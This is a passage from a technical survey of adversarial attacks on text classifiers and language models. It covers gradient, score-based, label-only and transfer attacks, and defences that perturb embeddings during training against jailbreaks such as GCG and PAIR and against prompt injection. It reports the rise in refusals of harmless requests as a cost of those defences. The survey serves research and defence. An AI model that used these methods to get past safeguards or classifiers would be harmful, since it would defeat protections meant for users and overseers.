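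On 1,000 test items per task, the attack by Guo and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on AG News, from 97.3 to 4.7 percent on Yelp reviews and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on IMDB film reviews. They cite an accuracy of 10.6 percent on AG News under BERT-Attack, a leading method at the time that used only the model's outputs. Their attack took about 20 seconds per example, and many of the texts also fooled models not used in the optimization. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) later used the same technique to choose pieces of words, with penalties for changes in appearance and length.

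These accuracy figures probably overstate how often the classifiers were wrong, because Guo and colleagues used software to measure similarity of meaning. One of their successful attacks was on a model for classifying whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed certain official values. The second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum level, and the attack changes "no" to "varying". The model's output changes from contradiction to implication, which is at least defensible for the new sentence.

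The attack can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. HotFlip can insert and delete letters by treating each insertion or deletion as a series of replacements that move the later letters by one place.

### Gradients and plain search on current models

Researchers have since used the same first-order idea to test the safeguards of language models and to study what the models' internal features respond to.

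*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods of searching for text on four open-weight language models, including Google's Gemma 4. It gave every method the same computing limit and ranked them by how far they lowered the loss in a test of the models' safeguards. Two refined gradient-guided methods led, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5. The standard gradient-guided method averaged about 4.5 and the best method without gradients about 5, but this difference was not statistically significant. HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method, and Guo and colleagues' method also did poorly. The ranking was similar on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search engines.

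The best gradient-free method is a version of the overall leader that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. It ranks about two places below the leader, more than the 1.48 needed for significance, which suggests that the gradient helps. But the leader also tested 128 candidates per step and the random version 32, so the gradient may not explain the whole gap. HotFlip's last place is consistent with the problem of long jumps, because Ben-Tov and Sharif's implementation accepts the edit with the best estimate without measuring its loss.

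These results may not carry over to attacks on classifiers, because the methods searched for text that did not have to preserve any meaning, while an altered film review must keep its original meaning. The gradient-free method also needed the models' output scores to compute the loss, so it would not work unchanged against a service that returns only text.

In *P(Yes)*, Stambler (2026) tested gradients on a harmless problem with a similar structure. A language model scores a completed logic puzzle or form by the probability it assigns to the answers being correct, and a search changes one or two answers at a time to raise that score. Stambler compared random changes with changes chosen using the gradient, on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

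| Model and tasks | Solved with random changes | Solved with gradient-chosen changes | Seconds per task, random and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 128 puzzles | 7 | 10 | 0.51 and 1.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 68 forms | 54 | 53 | 0.66 and 1.39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 128 puzzles | 11 | 7 | 0.19 and 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 68 forms | 17 | 19 | 0.25 and 0.78 |

The differences in tasks solved are small and come from single runs, but using the gradient consistently took two to four times as long. Stambler also tried blending the possible answers and then rounding, much as Guo and colleagues blended tokens. This solved fewer tasks than the best search over real answers in all four cases. On the larger model, for instance, it solved 23 puzzles, while the search solved 30.

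The gradient can't help much in these tasks because the forms have only 2 to 10 options per blank. It saves much more work when it narrows 30,000 possible tokens to a shortlist. Even so, both studies suggest that an attacker who can measure the loss but not its gradient may do only slightly worse than one with full white-box access.

### From tokens back to typed text

An attacker who searches over tokens must still submit text, which the target's tokenizer may split into different tokens. Guo and colleagues describe a search that ends with the tokens "jui" and "cy". Together they spell "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". Such mismatches affected about 2 percent of tokens and did little to change the attack's results. The researchers calculated all their accuracy figures after converting the tokens to text and back.

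Normalization can also change the edit. The uncased version of BERT lowercases its input, so HotFlip's "mooP" would reach the model as "moop". An attacker with a copy of the target's software can run each candidate through normalization and the tokenizer, and discard any that no longer work.

Both HotFlip and the attack of Guo and colleagues are text-level attacks, even though they compute with embeddings. The attacker uses the gradients and blended vectors only on their own computer, to find an edit they can type into the website's review form.

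## Attacking a model through its answers alone

An attacker without a model's parameters can't compute its gradients, but can still change the text and see how the output responds. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, divide such black-box attacks by what the attacker sees, and Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, add the transfer attack as a separate class. Together they give four kinds:

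- A score-based attack uses the probabilities or other confidence scores that the model gives to the labels.
- A decision-based attack, also known as a hard-label attack, uses only the label the model chooses.
- A blind attack uses no output at all.
- A transfer attack searches on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then submits the result to the target.

Transfer attacks overlap with the other kinds, because the term describes where the search takes place. The attacker may see the target's scores, its labels or nothing.

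Blind attacks need few resources but are weak. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) measured two of them on a film-review classifier with an accuracy of 89.95 percent. Changing a random word lowered the accuracy to about 87.7 percent. Translating the reviews into German and back lowered it to about 67.1 percent, though some of these errors may come from translations that changed the meaning.

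### Using scores to choose words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack that replaces words with synonyms. It first finds out which words matter. The attacker submits the original text, then submits it again with each word deleted in turn. A word's importance is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct label:

*I*(*w*) = *P*(correct label for the text) − *P*(correct label for the text without *w*)

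Suppose a classifier gives "This movie is great." a probability of 0.96 for "positive". If the probability falls to 0.95 without "movie" and to 0.70 without "great", the importance of each word is the size of the drop, 0.01 for "movie" and 0.26 for "great". When deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance. If deleting "great" instead lowered "positive" to 0.40, "negative" would rise from 0.04 to 0.60, and the importance of "great" would be 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12.

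The attack then works down the ranking, skipping very common words such as "the". For each word, it looks up as many as 50 synonyms and keeps those with the same part of speech. A separate model checks that the whole sentence keeps a similar meaning. If any remaining synonyms change the label, the attack picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the correct label's probability and goes on to the next word. The attacker finds the synonyms using a separate set of word vectors and has no access to the target model's embeddings.

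Ranking the words in a 100-word review by deleting each one in turn takes about 100 queries. If the attack then tries 50 synonyms for each of 10 words, it needs another 500, for a total of about 600. With white-box access, one backward pass could replace the 100 deletions.

The actual number of queries depends on how many synonyms fail the checks on grammar and meaning, which run on the attacker's computer, so each rejection saves a query. It also depends on how many words the attack tries without finding a synonym that helps. Jin and colleagues report roughly two to eight queries per word, which would be 200 to 800 for a 100-word review. Attacks on BERT took an average of 827 queries for Yelp reviews of 152 words, 1,134 for IMDB film reviews of 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of 885 words.

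On 1,000 test items per task, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent on IMDB, from 97.0 to 6.6 percent on Yelp and from 94.2 to 12.5 percent on AG News. In one negative review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which made a classifier label the review positive.

The ranking accounts for much of this success. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on AG News fell only to 80.8 percent. The check on sentence meaning slows the attack. Without it, the average number of queries on IMDB fell from 1,134 to 884 and BERT's accuracy fell slightly further, to 11.2 percent, but the altered reviews were less similar to the originals.

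### When the service returns only a label

A decision-based attacker learns very little from ranking words by deletion, because nearly every deletion leaves the label unchanged. Only texts close to the point where the label changes give the attacker useful information.

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues first looks for a version of the text that the model gets wrong, by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30 percent of the words. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, starting with the restorations that bring the meaning closest to the original.

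A genetic algorithm refines the result. It keeps a population of up to 30 altered texts, combines pairs of them word by word and tries other synonyms. It uses the target's labels only to discard texts that the target still classifies correctly. Among the rest, it favours those closest in meaning to the original, as scored by a similarity model on the attacker's own computer.

This attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.0 to 1.1 percent and changed 3.1 percent of the words. TextFooler changed 6.1 percent and left the accuracy at 13.6 percent, even though it could use the model's scores. But Maheshwary and colleagues do not report how many queries their attack used. Their settings allow up to 25 rounds of changes for each replaced word, with up to 50 synonyms per round. A review with 10 replaced words could therefore take 12,500 queries, about 20 times as many as in the TextFooler calculation,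 though most searches probably stop well short of this.

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later ran both attacks and their own new decision-based method against BERT, with a limit on the number of queries. The table gives the share of texts on which each attack succeeded, followed by the average share of words it changed.

| Reviews and query limit | TextFooler, with scores | Maheshwary and colleagues, labels only | LBA, labels only |
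|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, 50 queries | 14%, changing 11% | 91%, changing 31% | 91%, changing 14% |
| 20 words, 150 queries | 73%, changing 15% | 95%, changing 24% | 95%, changing 12% |
| 215 words, 400 queries | 40%, changing 3% | 87%, changing 23% | 87%, changing 4% |
| 215 words, 1,000 queries | 75%, changing 5% | 93%, changing 19% | 93%, changing 4% |

The two decision-based attacks have the same success rates because they start with the same random replacements. They change the label sooner than TextFooler, which uses more than half of a 400-query budget just to rank the words of a 215-word review. So an attacker who sees only labels doesn't necessarily need more queries to cause an error, but does use extra queries to make the change small. With 1,000 queries, the older attack still changed 19 percent of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 3.1 percent in the original experiment.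 The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests the original used many more queries.

(The shares of words changed are not fully comparable between attacks. They cover only the successful attempts, and the texts on which TextFooler succeeded early were probably the easier ones.)

LBA saves queries by rejecting many unpromising texts before submitting them to the target model. To judge a text, it combines measures of similarity and fluency with a count of how often a change at each position has coincided with a wrong label. Some of its successes are doubtful, however. When ten volunteers labeled altered texts from a run with a medium budget, their labels matched the originals for 90.6 percent of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4 percent of the short reviews. In many of the short reviews whose labels didn't match, the attack may have changed the opinion instead of fooling the model.

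The researchers also attacked three chatbot models, which they used as sentiment classifiers. With 200 queries per Yelp review, LBA succeeded on about 63 percent of reviews against Llama 2, 75 percent against Vicuna and 51 percent against a model they call GPT-4o. It had to change 22 percent of the words to fool the last model, compared with 8 percent for BERT. The paper gives this model's full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", which is OpenAI's name for a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model they tested. All three models were old by 2026, and the results don't show how the newest ones would do.

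Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, combine several decision-based attacks because different methods succeed on different texts. They report that optimized sequences of attacks did better than strong single attacks and simple hand-built sequences, including on large language models. Testing with only one method may therefore miss adversarial examples that a more persistent attacker would find.

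### Learning from earlier attempts

TextFooler starts again with every text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, lets an attacker reuse what earlier queries revealed.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy trained a model to rewrite texts. They first taught it to paraphrase and misspell, using five million pairs of texts. They then rewarded it for lowering the target model's probability for the correct label (weight 1), preserving the meaning (0.5) and keeping the wording close to the original (0.25).

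The rewriter reduced the film-review classifier's accuracy from 89.95 to 18.5 percent, but only to about 55.7 percent without the reinforcement learning stage. It reduced the accuracy of a news classifier that reads characters from 89.11 to about 24.8 percent. People's labels for 100 successful examples matched the original labels 94.6 percent of the time.

The paper gives no query counts, but most queries to the target happen during training, and the trained rewriter can alter a new review without making any more. It needs more knowledge than TextFooler because it learned from labeled reviews in the same collection as the target's training data, though not from the same reviews. This would be a gray-box attack under NIST's definitions.

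Zang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce the number of queries. Their attack learns which words to replace and which synonyms to use, and receives a reward when the correct label's probability falls. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it averaged 84 per text on short film-review sentences and 78 on AG News. A genetic algorithm choosing from the same synonyms averaged 366 and 640, and succeeded less often.

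Their decision-based results seem to contradict the idea that an attacker who sees only labels needs more queries. On AG News, the learned attack averaged only 55 queries without scores, and the genetic algorithm also used fewer than it did with scores. But the researchers had trained the decision-based version of the learned attack against a substitute model whose scores they could see. Average query counts can also mislead when success rates differ. An attacker who has the scores can always ignore them, so the best score-based attack can't need more queries than the best decision-based one. A particular score-based attack can still need more queries than a particular decision-based one.

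### Tests on commercial services

Zang and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment services, using the scores from Microsoft's Azure Text Analytics and only the labels from MeaningCloud. The learned attack averaged between 18 and 58 queries on Azure, depending on its source of synonyms, and about 33 on MeaningCloud. Each query took about a second, and 100 cost about 20 cents. At those rates, a 600-query attack would have taken ten minutes and cost 1.20 dollars. The services were also easy targets because they labeled only 72 to 73 percent of the original sentences correctly.

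Google's Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is, was an early target. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, used its public demonstration page, where anyone could type a phrase and see its score. They altered insulting words by hand. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" in one comment reduced its score from 84 to 20 percent, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" in another reduced it from 86 to 2 percent. The nine comments in their demonstration originally scored between 79 and 91 percent, and all nine scored 20 percent or less after the changes.

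These were selected examples, reported without a success rate or query count. Random misspellings worked less well, so the attacker needed to see the scores while looking for an edit. But an edit that worked in one comment often worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of useful misspellings and later apply it without seeing the scores. The scorer also made the opposite mistake, giving "It's not stupid and wrong" 83 percent, which suggests that it relied heavily on individual words.

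Perspective has since changed a great deal. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a newer model that reads characters, and includes examples of comments with up to half their characters obscured. Such a model may cope better with misspellings, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found that the updated service still had serious shortcomings on several kinds of toxic language.

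Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, also retrained the model without numbering the versions. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers rescored the same texts with a later version. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The 2017 scores therefore can't show how the service behaves now. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and nobody will be able to test it then.

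In 2018, Li, Ji and colleagues published TextBugger, which automates this kind of search, and used it on a range of commercial services. Its black-box version uses scores to find important words, then misspells them or replaces them with similar words. They reported that it succeeded on every IMDB review they tried against Amazon's Comprehend service. Success rates were lower in other tests. Jin and colleagues cite a rate of 86.7 percent against an older type of neural network, and in the comparison by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, TextBugger succeeded against BERT on 45 percent of IMDB reviews with 400 queries and 76 percent with 1,000. The Amazon result describes the service as it was in 2018, since a provider can replace the underlying model without changing the interface.

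In 2021, Boucher and colleagues attacked models using characters that change the model's input but not what a reader sees. They added invisible characters, replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and used control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. One change could noticeably harm a model's performance, and three were enough to break most of the models they tested. The attacks needed no gradients and worked on commercial systems from Google and Microsoft.

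A provider can block many of these tricks without retraining its model. For instance, BERT's standard software removes zero-width characters before tokenization, although it leaves Cyrillic letters in place. Whether a service is still vulnerable therefore depends largely on how it normalizes text now, which may have changed since 2021.

### Searching on a substitute model

A transfer attacker works on a substitute model, where they can use gradients and make as many attempts as they like. The resulting text fools the target only if the two models make similar mistakes.

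Jin and colleagues tested how often TextFooler's attacks transfer by taking texts that had fooled one model and measuring another model's accuracy on them. Lower accuracy means the attack transferred better. SNLI is a collection of short sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Task | Model used for the search | Target | Target's usual accuracy | Accuracy on the altered texts |
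|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN | 89.2% | 74.9% |
| SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% |

Reviews that fooled WordCNN, a small convolutional network, had almost no effect on BERT. Transfer was much stronger for the sentence pairs, but the results may overstate it. When people labeled altered SNLI pairs, their answers agreed with those for the originals only 85 percent of the time. If an edit changes the correct answer, several models may correctly give the new answer, and the researchers would count each as fooled.

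TextFooler's examples transfer poorly partly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes. Suppose replacing "great" with "grand" lowers the substitute's probability for "positive" to 0.49. The attack has succeeded on the substitute, but a slightly different target might still give "positive" a probability of 0.70. An attacker who plans to transfer the text can keep searching until the substitute gives a wrong label high probability, or until the same text fools several substitutes. Both usually require larger edits.

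The attacker must know the target's task and labels, since a substitute that classifies film reviews is of little use against a spam filter. They also need data similar to the target's training data. If they can query the target, they can label their own texts with its answers and train the substitute to imitate it, as in the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. This uses up queries, but the attacker can then reuse the substitute for many texts. Without queries, they need a public collection of similar data.

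Knowing the architecture can help, but similar architectures don't guarantee transfer. Jin and colleagues conclude that texts made on more accurate models transfer better, which would let an attacker choose a strong substitute without knowing the target's design. Their figures give this little support, since texts made on BERT transferred better than those made on the alternative model for only one of the four targets other than BERT. Maheshwary and colleagues claim better transfer than earlier attacks. On IMDB, their texts transferred better than TextFooler's for four of the six pairs of models, but slightly worse for the two pairs in which BERT was the substitute.

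A low transfer rate can be enough if the attacker can submit several texts. If one in ten works on the target, an attacker who can see whether each attempt works needs ten submissions on average. The best substitute may be the open-weight model that the provider fine-tuned to make the target. Researchers have found that text optimized on open-weight language models can get past the safeguards of closed ones.

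## Perturbing word embeddings during training

HotFlip and similar attacks use embeddings only to find better words. Researchers first perturbed embeddings to train more accurate classifiers. They were adapting adversarial training, in which a model learns from both adversarial and unmodified examples. With images, this can make a model harder to fool and more accurate on ordinary pictures.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, wanted the same gain in accuracy for text. Adversarial training needs small changes to many input numbers at once, which one-hot vectors don't allow, so they changed the word embeddings instead of the words. They proposed this only to improve accuracy, not as a defence.

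### The perturbation and its size

For each training text, the method computes the perturbation

*r* = −ε · *g* / ‖*g*‖₂, where *g* = ∇ₛ log *p*(*y* | *s*; θ̂)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the text's embeddings, joined end to end into one long vector.
- *y* is the correct label, and *p*(*y* | *s*; θ̂) is the probability that the model gives it.
- θ̂ is the model's current parameters, which stay fixed during this calculation.
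- *g* is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the embeddings.
- ‖*g*‖₂ is the length of *g*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- ε is the length of the perturbation, which the researcher chooses.

Dividing *g* by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ε sets the length of *r* to ε. The minus sign makes the correct label less probable, so *r* points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Perturbations of length ε or less form a ball around the original embeddings, called an ε-ball. To a first approximation, *r* raises the loss more than any other perturbation in the ball, by ε‖*g*‖₂.

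In the toy model used to explain HotFlip, the current token's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −2). Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, *g* is (−0.5, 2), with a length of about 2.06. With an ε of 0.1, *r* is about (0.024, −0.097), and the loss rises by about 0.21. The new embedding, (1.024, −0.097), is not the embedding of any candidate token.

At each training step, the program computes *r* for the current model, adds the loss on *s* + *r* to the ordinary loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower the sum. Training could make every embedding 100 times longer, so that a perturbation of length ε would hardly matter, without making the model any more stable. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues first normalized the embeddings, shifting and scaling them so that each component had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training text, weighted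 by word frequency.

Normalization also makes it possible to judge how large ε is. In the film-review experiment, a review averaged 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers. These roughly 61,000 numbers form a vector with a typical length of about 247. An ε of 5, which worked well, is 2 percent of that length. But ε limits the perturbation of the whole review, so the method can concentrate most of it on a few important words.

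### A version that needs no labels

The formula for *r* requires the correct label, but unlabeled reviews are much easier to collect. Virtual adversarial training uses the model's own output in place of the label. It looks for the perturbation that changes this output most, then trains the model to give the same output with and without the perturbation.

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If a small shift changes the probabilities for "positive" and "negative" from 0.96 and 0.04 to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.96 · ln(0.96/0.90) + 0.04 · ln(0.04/0.10), or about 0.025. With no shift, the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and does not indicate which way to move the embeddings. The method therefore adds a tiny random vector to the embeddings and computes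 the gradient there. It scales this gradient to length ε, this time with a plus sign because the aim is to increase the divergence.

### What the film-review experiment found

Miyato and colleagues tested both versions on IMDB reviews, using an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order. They had 25,000 labeled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabeled reviews, and 25,000 reviews for testing. As a control, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with scaled random noise.

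| Perturbation during training | Reviews perturbed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 7.39% |
| Random noise | Labeled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | Labeled | 6.21% |
| Random noise | Labeled and unlabeled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | Labeled and unlabeled | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | Labeled and unlabeled | 6.09% |

The virtual version made about 370 fewer errors than the baseline on the 25,000 test reviews. Some of this gain came from perturbing more reviews, since random noise also worked better when it was applied to the unlabeled ones too. But on the same reviews, adversarial perturbations always worked better than noise. In a space with 61,000 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with typically only about 0.4 percent of its length in the gradient's direction, so noise barely tests the model's weak points.

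Training with perturbations also changed the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", probably because the two words appear in similar sentences. It was the 19th-closest after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. If a small shift could turn "good" into "bad", the model could not label both correctly, so this training pushed them apart.

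On short snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, the virtual version alone raised the error from 17.9 to 19.1 percent, while the ordinary adversarial version lowered it to 16.8 percent. The researchers suspect that the large unlabeled collection outweighed the few labeled snippets, so training favored stable predictions over correct ones. None of their experiments tested the classifiers against altered text.

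### Using the method to defend language models

Later researchers applied similar perturbations to BERT, mostly to improve its performance. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used them to defend language models that are trained to refuse certain requests. Attackers reword such a request until the model answers it. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained to resist shifted embeddings would also resist altered text.

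Earlier work trained models on altered text directly. The R2D2 method uses GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a gradient-guided search over tokens, to find text to add to the requests in its training data. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that producing one such example takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 20 for ten gradient steps on the embeddings.

They allow a separate perturbation δᵢ for each of the *n* tokens in a request, with its own limit:

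‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every *i* from 1 to *n*

Unlike the perturbations Miyato and colleagues used, these can move every token by the full ε at once. The researchers set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings. The values in their main text are between 0.05 and 0.1, but their appendix gives 0.3 for two models.

The ten steps search for shifts that make a prohibited answer more probable. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make a refusal more probable and the prohibited answer less probable on the shifted embeddings. A model trained only in this way might learn to refuse everything. CAT, one version of the method, prevents this by adding ordinary conversations to the training data. CAPO, another version, doesn't use these conversations and instead penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

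The paper's headline figure, a 299-fold reduction in total passes, is for CAPO. The same count gives a reduction of about 708-fold for CAT. Both figures reflect differences in how many examples each method trains on, as well as a search that takes less compute. The saving in money seems smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr costs 192 dollars with R2D2 and 20 dollars with CAT.

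### Protection against text that people can type

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with three text-level attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens that often looks like nonsense. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model reword the request repeatedly. The table gives the share of 40 prohibited requests on which each attack succeeded before and after training with CAT.

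| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings also protected every model against GCG, a text attack. Protection against rewording was uneven. CAT did not lower PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 Mini, but CAPO reduced the success rates of all three attacks on that model to zero. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only 40 requests. Two successes in 40, or 5 percent, are compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 17 percent.

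The perturbations were responsible for the improvement. When the researchers trained the models the same way without them, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points against Gemma and rose by 2.5 against Phi-3 Mini, a change of one request in each case. When they computed the perturbations with one gradient step instead of ten, the rate against Gemma still fell by 62.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is limited evidence, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

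After CAT, the models remained vulnerable to embedding attacks with no size limit, which an attacker who can run an open-weight model can carry out. They also became less useful. Phi-3 Mini answered 97.5 percent of a set of harmless requests phrased like the prohibited ones, such as "Tell me a story", before CAT but only 65 percent afterward.

### Why shifted vectors can help against changed words

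A ball around an embedding with a radius of 5 or 10 percent of the embedding's length is unlikely to contain another token's embedding, so the model probably never trains on a real replacement. The training can still help, and HotFlip's estimate of a replacement's effect suggests why. The estimate can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the two embeddings. Training against small perturbations pushes the model toward shorter gradients, which lowers this limit for every replacement. But the estimate is unreliable over long distances, and a distant token may lie in a region where training hasn't made the model's output stable.

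*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error that text appended to an input can cause, and shows that this bound falls as the radius of the perturbations used in training grows. The proof covers linear transformers, a simplified kind of network, trained on linear regression. It is evidence that training on perturbed embeddings can in principle make a model robust to changes in its input text, but it doesn't give a success rate for attacks on a working chatbot. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the same theory led to an extra penalty that improves the training.

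### Rewordings that the training misses

Independent tests have confirmed that models trained with CAT resist optimized tokens but remain vulnerable to rewording. Dékány and colleagues trained four models with CAT and attacked each in seven ways, including with unaltered requests. GCG, which optimizes tokens, succeeded on 5 to 12.5 percent of 40 requests, compared with 47.5 to 85 percent for the undefended models. PAIR, which rewords requests, still succeeded on 55 to 72.5 percent. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate was 67.5 percent before training and 70 percent after.

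Real attackers can try several methods, so the researchers also counted the requests for which at least one attack succeeded. They compared CAT with training on paraphrased requests and with their own method, MixAT, which perturbs the embeddings of both original and paraphrased requests.

| Model | No defence | Embedding perturbations (CAT) | Paraphrases | Both combined (MixAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
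| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Training on embedding perturbations alone or on text alone left most requests open to some attack. Training on paraphrases left the models exposed to GCG, while CAT left them exposed to paraphrases. Combining the two methods worked far better because each covered changes that the other missed.

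Part of the improvement may come from models refusing more requests of every kind. On a set of 250 harmless requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones, the undefended Qwen2.5 32B complied with 98.8 percent. Compliance fell to 42 percent with CAT and 47.2 percent with MixAT, but only to 92 percent with paraphrases alone.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues found a still larger gap in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026). Their group includes Günnemann and Schwinn, who helped develop CAT. They used a modified version of CAT with no ε-ball, in which only the number of gradient steps limits the perturbation. Training Llama 3 8B this way reduced GCG's success rate on 100 requests from 39 to 4 percent. Fluent prompts written by another language model still succeeded on 88 percent, down from 98 percent.

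They attribute this to the training texts. Perturbing embeddings makes a model stable around the prompts it trains on, but a request in different words may lie far from all of them. They therefore generated more varied prompts and perturbed their embeddings, which reduced the success rate of fluent prompts to 32 percent. Training on the new prompts without perturbation reduced it further, to 23 percent, but an attack that tries many random alterations then succeeded on 88 percent of requests, compared with none when the embeddings were perturbed.

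### Comparisons with training on text

The case for perturbing embeddings rests partly on how little computation it takes, so a text method that also takes little computation and works better would weaken it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found such a method for defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email. Their undefended version of Llama 3.1 8B followed 98.1 percent of the injected instructions in a standard test. Training on simple injections from a fixed template reduced this to 1.8 percent.

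They then tried six ways of training with embeddings, which gave rates between 2.2 and 7 percent. Each inserted ten freely adjustable vectors into the injected text instead of keeping real tokens' embeddings within an ε-ball. Ten gradient steps gave more protection than five but often damaged the model, in the worst case lowering its score on a test of general knowledge from 46.5 to 25.9 percent. The embedding methods still removed most of the vulnerability. The comparison used one model and one standard test, so stronger attacks might have changed the methods' ranking.

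Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made a similar comparison on models that score texts. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a language model's answers. The attacker edits a poor text until it outscores a good one. The table gives the average number of editing steps this took, counting a failed attack as 512 steps. "Simple edits" are random changes such as misspellings and repeated words.

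| Model and attack | No adversarial training | Embedding perturbations | Training on the same kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, simple edits | 62.7 | 80.2 | 161 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Reranker, simple edits | 122 | 168 | 270 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 |
| Reward model, simple edits | 97.9 | 148 | 256 |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 93.8 | 123 | 258 |

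Perturbing embeddings during training made every one of these attacks harder, but always by less than training on the edits themselves did. When allowed up to 512 steps, the attacks still succeeded at least 89 percent of the time against the models trained on perturbed embeddings. The extra steps could stop an attacker limited to a few queries, but would only delay one who can make many.

Perturbing embeddings during training gave little protection when the attacker inserted whole sentences. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the retriever's score 31.2 percent of the time without adversarial training and 28.2 percent of the time with perturbed embeddings. Training on inserted sentences reduced the rate to 10.2 percent.

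Tamber and colleagues also found that perturbing embeddings during training improved the performance of two of their three models, the benefit Miyato and colleagues had originally wanted. It raised the retriever's average score for search quality from 57.0 to 58.1, more than any other training method they tried, and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2. The reward model's accuracy stayed at 63.3 percent.

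## The argument that embedding perturbations are unrealistic

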